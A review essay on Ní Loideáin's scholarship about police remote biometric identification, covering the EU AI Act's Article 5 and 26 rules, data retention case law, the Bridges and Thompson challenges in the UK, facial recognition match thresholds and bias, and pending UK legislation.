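The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That August, Ní Loideáin published *A Trustworthy Framework That Respects Fundamental Rights?*, which analyses the proposed rules on "remote biometric identification". This means identifying people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces, voices or gait with a database. Live facial recognition is the best-known form.

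She wrote, wrongly, that the draft's restrictions on real-time identification in public places did "not apply to law enforcement". Article 5 of the draft banned real-time identification specifically for law enforcement, unless it was strictly necessary for one of three purposes: searching for particular potential victims of crime, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or finding suspects in certain crimes. Even then, police needed a national law permitting the use and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Ní Loideáin welcomed the approval requirement. Her more detailed objections are to the breadth of the exceptions, and the mistake does not affect them.

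Ní Loideáin's standard was *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), in which the Court of Justice reviewed French rules that let intelligence agencies collect people's phone data. The court allowed agencies to collect location data in real time only about people they had a "valid reason to suspect" of involvement in terrorism, and only after independent review. She argued that identifying faces in real time is comparably intrusive.

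The analogy is imperfect because a phone can reveal one person's movements continuously, while a camera may see a passer-by for a few seconds. But the camera also scans everyone else in the street, which is closer to another part of the judgment. The court allowed automated analysis of all users' data only during a serious threat to national security. Applied to cameras, that limit would rule out scanning a crowd for an ordinary murder suspect.

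Ní Loideáin first objected to the distinction between "real-time" and "post" identification, which depended on whether there was a "significant delay" between capturing an image and identifying the person. The draft did not specify how long a significant delay was. She also asked why a delay should make identification less intrusive. Police could run a day's footage of a protest through the software overnight and identify thousands of people. Both European courts treat real-time access as more intrusive, and she later complained that neither had explained why. Her criticism is persuasive but awkward for her, because *La Quadrature du Net* sets its strictest conditions for real-time collection. If the distinction is unsound, she needs another basis for applying those conditions to recorded footage.

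The permitted aims also went well beyond terrorism. Police could look for suspects in any of 32 categories of crime, including fraud and forgery, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. Ní Loideáin mainly criticised the search for potential victims, which she considered vague enough to invite arbitrary use. She left out the word "specific", which made this aim sound vaguer than it was, but "potential victims" could still cover a great many people.

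Authorities could approve a request on the basis of "objective evidence or clear indications". She thought "clear indications" fell below the standard in *La Quadrature du Net*, although the passage she quoted requires only a valid reason to suspect someone. She argued more convincingly that the draft contradicted itself, because it allowed use only when "strictly necessary" but required the approving authority to check whether use was "necessary" and proportionate.

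Her objection to the duty to consider the harm of refusing is weaker. She called the duty "coercive" and said it reversed the burden of proof, but she did not mention that the same provision also required authorities to consider the consequences for people's rights. A judge can hardly assess proportionality without asking what might happen if the police do not use the system.

Finally, she objected that the draft allowed police to use emotion recognition and lie detectors, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. People express anger or fear differently across cultures and situations, so software that scans a crowd for threatening faces will often be wrong. This objection does not depend on a legal analogy, because police cannot show that they need a tool that does not work.

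### The Act as adopted

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on real-time identification in public places. National governments wanted exceptions for the police, and the Act the EU adopted in June 2024 is a compromise.

| Her objection | The Act as adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear line between "real-time" and "post" | "Significant delay" remains undefined, but Article 26 adds limits on "post" identification | Partly met |
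| Broad aims | Article 5 covers victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, missing people, serious threats, and suspects in 16 types of crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Partly met |
| "Clear indications" | Article 5 keeps the phrase | Not met |
| Weighing the harm of refusing | Article 5 keeps the duty, alongside the consequences for rights | Not met |
| Police emotion recognition | Still allowed as high-risk; Article 5 bans it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses | Not met |

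The Act addressed the contradiction over necessity by requiring authorities to check that the use stays within what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people covered. Ní Loideáin doubted emotion recognition because expressions vary between cultures and situations, and the Act's preamble gives much the same reason for doubt. The legislators used it to protect employees and students, but not people the police question.

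Article 26 requires police who search recorded footage for a suspect to obtain approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. This exception is large because identifying someone on CCTV is the most obvious use of facial recognition software. Article 26 also prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person.

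Article 27 of the AI Act comes closer to what Ní Loideáin and Rachel Adams wanted from the GDPR's impact assessments. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies must identify the groups likely to be affected, the risks of harm to them and the arrangements for human oversight. They must notify a regulator of the results. But police register their systems in a non-public section of the EU database, so outsiders will find it hard to check the assessments.

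### Which rules apply now

Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Articles 26 and 27 were due to follow in August 2026, but a few days before that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also add new prohibitions and make it easier to process personal data to detect bias.

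The delay makes the line between "real-time" and "post" identification more important, since only the real-time rules are in force. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches, made attending them a petty offence, and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Campaigners argued that rapid matching of the images would count as real-time identification, which Article 5 does not allow for petty offences. If it counted as "post", the AI Act's restrictions on it did not yet apply, leaving mainly data protection law and the Charter. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 do not bind courts, but they help by suggesting that a delay before identification is significant once the person has probably left the place.

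Police who use real-time identification may not benefit from the whole postponement, because Article 5 makes an Article 27 assessment a condition of approval. For other systems, the wait could be longer than it looks, because the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the amendments, but for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the problem. If legislators agree with her, they could weaken Article 26 before any police force has had to follow it.

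### The 2025 book

Ní Loideáin returned to data retention in *EU Data Privacy Law and Serious Crime* (Oxford University Press, 2025). The book covers phone and internet metadata and airline passenger records, and identifies three threats to the right to private life.

The two European courts' standards converge in some places and diverge in others. After *Big Brother Watch*, Ní Loideáin warned of a clear divergence. The gap has since narrowed a little from both sides. In *Ekimdzhiev v Bulgaria* (2022), the Strasbourg Court required the same kinds of safeguards for retained metadata as for secret surveillance. In 2024 the Court of Justice allowed a French agency, under conditions, to use retained internet addresses to identify people suspected of online copyright infringement.

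Another threat is the strained dialogue between the Court of Justice and national courts. In 2021, for example, France's highest administrative court applied *La Quadrature du Net* but read national security broadly enough to preserve most of the French data retention system.

The remaining threat Ní Loideáin identifies is that the Court of Justice has become the leading EU institution in making data retention policy. Although she prefers the Court's standards, she thinks legislatures should set the rules. Judges decide only the cases that reach them and cannot design a complete system.

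In *EU Data Nullification*, Peter Charleton, an Irish Supreme Court judge, and Victoria O'Connor argue that the Court of Justice's "activist" reading of the Charter destroys evidence, shields criminals and obstructs searches for missing people. The Irish case of Graham Dwyer, convicted of murder partly on phone data, supports them only in part. In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed in his case that states may not keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight serious crime. But Ireland's Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 2024, so a conviction can survive even if the data was retained under an unlawful law. The greater loss is to future investigations, because the data may no longer exist.

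The book recommends ways to strengthen privacy in future EU data retention policy, according to the publisher's description, which does not list them. Journals do not appear to have reviewed the book yet. Lawyers and academics discussed it at a Trinity College Dublin launch in October 2025 and at a book club session of CPDP, a data protection conference, in May 2026.

The recommendations may soon matter for new legislation. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reported in July that the Commission was assessing the need for a new EU framework on data retention. An expert group convened by the Commission had broadly concluded that one was needed. A new proposal would need evidence for its retention period. Ní Loideáin found that the 2006 Data Retention Directive lacked such evidence.

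## Police facial recognition in the UK, 2020 to 2026

The EU's AI Act does not bind British police, and no British statute deals specifically with live facial recognition. In her 2024 chapter, *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, Ní Loideáin asks whether the law that the police rely on instead meets the legality condition of Article 8. She focuses on *Bridges v South Wales Police*, the first case in the world on the legality of a police facial recognition system.

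### Bridges v South Wales Police

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that police cameras had scanned his face twice in Cardiff. In December 2017 he passed within 6 to 10 feet of a police van on a busy shopping street, and in March 2018 he attended a protest at a defence exhibition.

According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), software in a police van compared shoppers with 919 people on three watchlists: one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. It produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. The software immediately deleted the biometric data of everyone who did not match. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018.

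Nobody disputed that this interfered with private life. The force said its legal basis was the common law (law developed by judges), which gives the police a general duty to prevent and detect crime. In 2019 the High Court agreed that this was enough. It followed Lord Sumption, a Supreme Court judge, who had written that the common law lets the police gather information unless they use "intrusive methods", such as entering private property or assaulting someone. The court thought the cameras were no more intrusive than ordinary CCTV.

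Ní Loideáin objects that the High Court did not engage with the six safeguards, although Bridges had called for similar rules. The judges required less detail because they thought facial recognition revealed less than DNA and because the cameras were not secret. She sees this reasoning as an example of the hierarchy of intrusiveness.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on legality. It held that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Officers could list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and no document set criteria for choosing a location. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias.

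Ní Loideáin traces both faults in the policies to the six safeguards. She is right about the watchlists, since one safeguard requires the law to define the categories of people affected. But none of the six concerns location. The judges had to adapt a list developed for telephone tapping, which suggests that a fixed list of safeguards will not cover every new technology.

### What the Strasbourg Court left open

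Lord Sumption's account of police powers came from the case of John Catt, a peaceful protester. The police had kept an "extremism database" with more than 60 records of his attendance at demonstrations between 2005 and 2009. The Supreme Court ruled for the police, but in January 2019 the Strasbourg Court ruled for Catt.

The Strasbourg judges saw "significant ambiguity" in the criteria for collecting the data, but they skipped the legality condition and decided the case on proportionality. Ní Loideáin regards this as a missed chance to examine whether vague common law powers give people the minimum protection that the rule of law requires. Two of the judges made a similar complaint, calling the quality of the law the point "where the crux of the case lies". Eight months later, in *Bridges*, the High Court relied on Lord Sumption's account of these powers. It could hardly have done so if Strasbourg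 had found them too vague.

In the chapter, Ní Loideáin expected the Strasbourg Court to rule on live facial recognition eventually. It did so in *Glukhin v Russia* in July 2023, before the chapter appeared. The judges required the highest level of justification for live use, which supports her position. But they again left the legality question undecided, and because the case concerned one wanted man, it does not settle what duties the police have towards passers-by such as Bridges.

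### The case for legislation

Ní Loideáin agrees with a House of Lords committee that the courts cannot be expected to set the framework for new technologies. She argues that judgments are not systematic, comprehensive or based on evidence, that they come only when somebody sues, and that they cover only the issues in that case. She therefore wants legislation specific to facial recognition, with particular attention to how police compile and use watchlists.

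This goes further than the Court of Appeal did in *Bridges*. The court found the use of the cameras proportionate. It considered the effect on the claimant negligible, and did not give that effect more weight just because many other people had experienced the same thing. It also did not hold that Parliament had to pass a statute. The judges faulted the police policies for what they left out, so a force could comply by writing better ones.

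In February 2024, the facial recognition software of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The Met later paid him a settlement and adopted a new policy. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged that policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, but the High Court ruled against them in April 2026 (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

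The new policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect certain events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be present. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local policing area. Officers may also use "operational experience" to identify hotspots. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that this means the force's collective experience, not an individual officer's intuition.

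The claimants' expert calculated that the hotspot rules would allow cameras in 85% of London, a figure he later reduced to 62%. The court refused to admit his reports because the percentage did not show whether officers would choose locations arbitrarily. The court's decision may be right in law, but the figure would be relevant to a legislature deciding how much of a city the police may scan.

The case illustrates Ní Loideáin's reasons better than *Bridges* does. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty. The judges also declined to consider the possible effects of permanent cameras, because that would be speculation. Page (2026) likewise argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

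The High Court's judgment weakens Ní Loideáin's legal argument. She wrote that the UK's patchwork of rules fell short of "lawful and trustworthy public policy", but the court has now found the Metropolitan Police's policy lawful without a new statute. Her argument about who should write the rules is stronger. English courts generally hold public bodies to their published policies, but the Met can replace its policy without a vote in Parliament, and other forces can adopt different ones.

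### Match thresholds and bias

Facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and alerts officers when the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer wanted people are missed but produces more false alerts. Manufacturers usually suggest a threshold, but the police can change it. Ní Loideáin's most specific proposal is for legislation to make the police publish the threshold they use and explain any departure from the manufacturer's default. She also wants police impact assessments to address the risk of bias.

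She cites a 2023 study in which the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested software used by the Met and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.6, the NPL estimated one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by when the watchlist held 10,000 people, and one for every 60,000 when it held 1,000. At 0.64, it found no false alerts.

The Met's record on the street is similar. Holgate and Farbey report one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January and early September 2024, when the threshold was mostly 0.6. The Met then used a threshold of 0.64 and counted 10 false alerts from about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025.

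The table applies these rates to a crowd of 470,000, roughly the number of people who passed the cameras in a recent pilot in Croydon, south London, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

| Threshold | Where the rate comes from | Expected false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | NPL test, watchlist of 10,000 | 78 |
| 0.6 | NPL test, watchlist of 1,000 | 8 |
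| Mostly 0.6 | Met deployments, 2024 | 14 |
| 0.64 | NPL test | None found in the test |
| 0.64 | Met deployments, 2024 to 2025 | 1 or 2 |

At thresholds of 0.6 and above, the NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, false alerts increased, and Black people had more of them than Asian or white people. Because higher thresholds produce fewer false alerts, a gap is harder to detect, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the gap has gone. Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, but 10 cases are too few to establish whether the gap remains.

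A later NPL test, published in December 2025, found a much larger gap in different software, which police use to search the Police National Database for a face from a recorded image. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned false matches 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then reversed the change when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

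The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a new algorithm for these searches as highly accurate and without bias, but gives no error rates. Forces can start using it in 2027.

The reversal is a good argument for Ní Loideáin's proposal, because a duty to publish would have forced the police to defend the lower threshold in public. The police would also need to publish the watchlist's size and the error rates for each ethnic group, because people could learn too little from the threshold alone. In the NPL's test, a watchlist ten times longer produced ten times as many false alerts at the same threshold.

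### The Turing study and the ethics group

Ní Loideáin also co-wrote *The Future of Biometric Technology for Policing and Law Enforcement* (Stockwell, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The study drew on interviews with 35 experts, a workshop with police, government and regulators, and a nationally representative survey of 662 people.

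The survey found that 60% were comfortable with police using biometric systems to identify people, for example to find a suspect in a crowd. Only 29% were comfortable with systems that infer something about a person, such as lie detectors. Police forces were trusted to use biometrics by 79%, and retailers by 38%. Sharing biometric data between police and companies made 57% uncomfortable. The benefits were expected to outweigh the concerns by 53%, while 24% expected the reverse. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is too small to affect these comparisons.

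For most uses, respondents preferred explicit regulation to a ban. The survey therefore supports Ní Loideáin's call for clear rules, but gives little support to campaigners for a total ban on police facial recognition.

Stockwell and colleagues recommend a wider legal definition that would cover software for inferring emotions or sorting people into groups. They also want a public register of the biometric systems police use, guidance on searching recorded images, and compulsory testing by an independent body such as the NPL. They say the law should ban scientifically untested uses if the risk to people is unacceptable. This is consistent with Ní Loideáin's objection to emotion recognition in the draft AI Act.

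In 2021 the Home Office ethics group, which she had joined in 2019, published a briefing on the ethics of police and private organisations working together on live facial recognition. The briefing followed a public row over King's Cross in London, where the Met had supplied images to a private landowner that ran its own facial recognition cameras. The group recommended independent oversight of such partnerships. Its advice does not bind ministers, and because the briefing was collective work, it is not a reliable guide to her own views.

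### The government's plan

The government now agrees that the UK needs a statute. It consulted from December 2025 to February 2026, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promised specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies. A new independent regulator would monitor compliance and could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government also plans a statutory code of practice for the police and another for private companies.

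Bridges had argued that police should use the cameras only where there was reasonable suspicion, or a real possibility, that a wanted person was there, but neither court thought the law required this. The Home Office now wants legislation that would go further than the courts by limiting use to cases where officers believe wanted people "could be present". Parliament can evidently add limits that judges will not, as Ní Loideáin argued, but this one is weak because a wanted person could be present almost anywhere in central London.

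The government also promises independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, which addresses part of her concern about thresholds. It does not say in its announcement that forces will have to publish the thresholds they use.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code. The division matters for Ní Loideáin's argument because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than an Act. Webster also asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the regulator would have enough money. On 17 November he was still waiting for the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

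Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that digital rights groups wrote to the Home Office in June with what they consider the minimum human rights protections. MPs will examine police technology, including live facial recognition, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). Scotland may legislate before its police start using the technology, as its biometrics commissioner has urged, according to Biometric Update's *Ireland body camera bill prompts debate over use of recorded footage*.

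Police in England are expanding their use of facial recognition before legislation to govern it is in place. A pilot in Croydon used cameras mounted on lampposts and other street structures and led to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the area fell 10.5% compared with the previous year, but that comparison alone cannot show that the cameras caused the fall. The force planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

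In November, Privacy International (2026) reported that the Met had begun a six-month trial giving 100 officers facial recognition on their mobile devices. The policy the High Court approved in April governs a dedicated CCTV system. Its rules on where to place cameras are poorly suited to a device an officer carries, so the judgment is of little help in deciding whether the new trial is lawful.

### Data flows from the EU

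Ní Loideáin has also argued that weakening UK human rights law would endanger the flow of personal data from the EU. In June 2021 the European Commission adopted two adequacy decisions, one under the GDPR and one under the Law Enforcement Directive. They allow companies and police in the EU to send personal data to the UK without extra safeguards, because the Commission considers the UK's data protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

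The Commission has to consider a country's respect for human rights when it makes an adequacy decision, and it treated the UK's membership of the ECHR as particularly important. The Court of Justice can also strike down these decisions, as it did for transfers to the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance law.

The risk would be greatest if the UK left the ECHR, which the Conservative Party promised in October 2025 to do if it won power. Repealing the Human Rights Act alone would be less serious, since people could still take their cases to the court in Strasbourg. But they could no longer rely on the Act in British courts, as Bridges did.

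The Commission renewed both decisions in December 2025, even though Parliament had loosened the UK's rules on automated decision-making. They run until 27 December 2031, but the Commission can suspend or repeal them earlier if UK protection falls too far.
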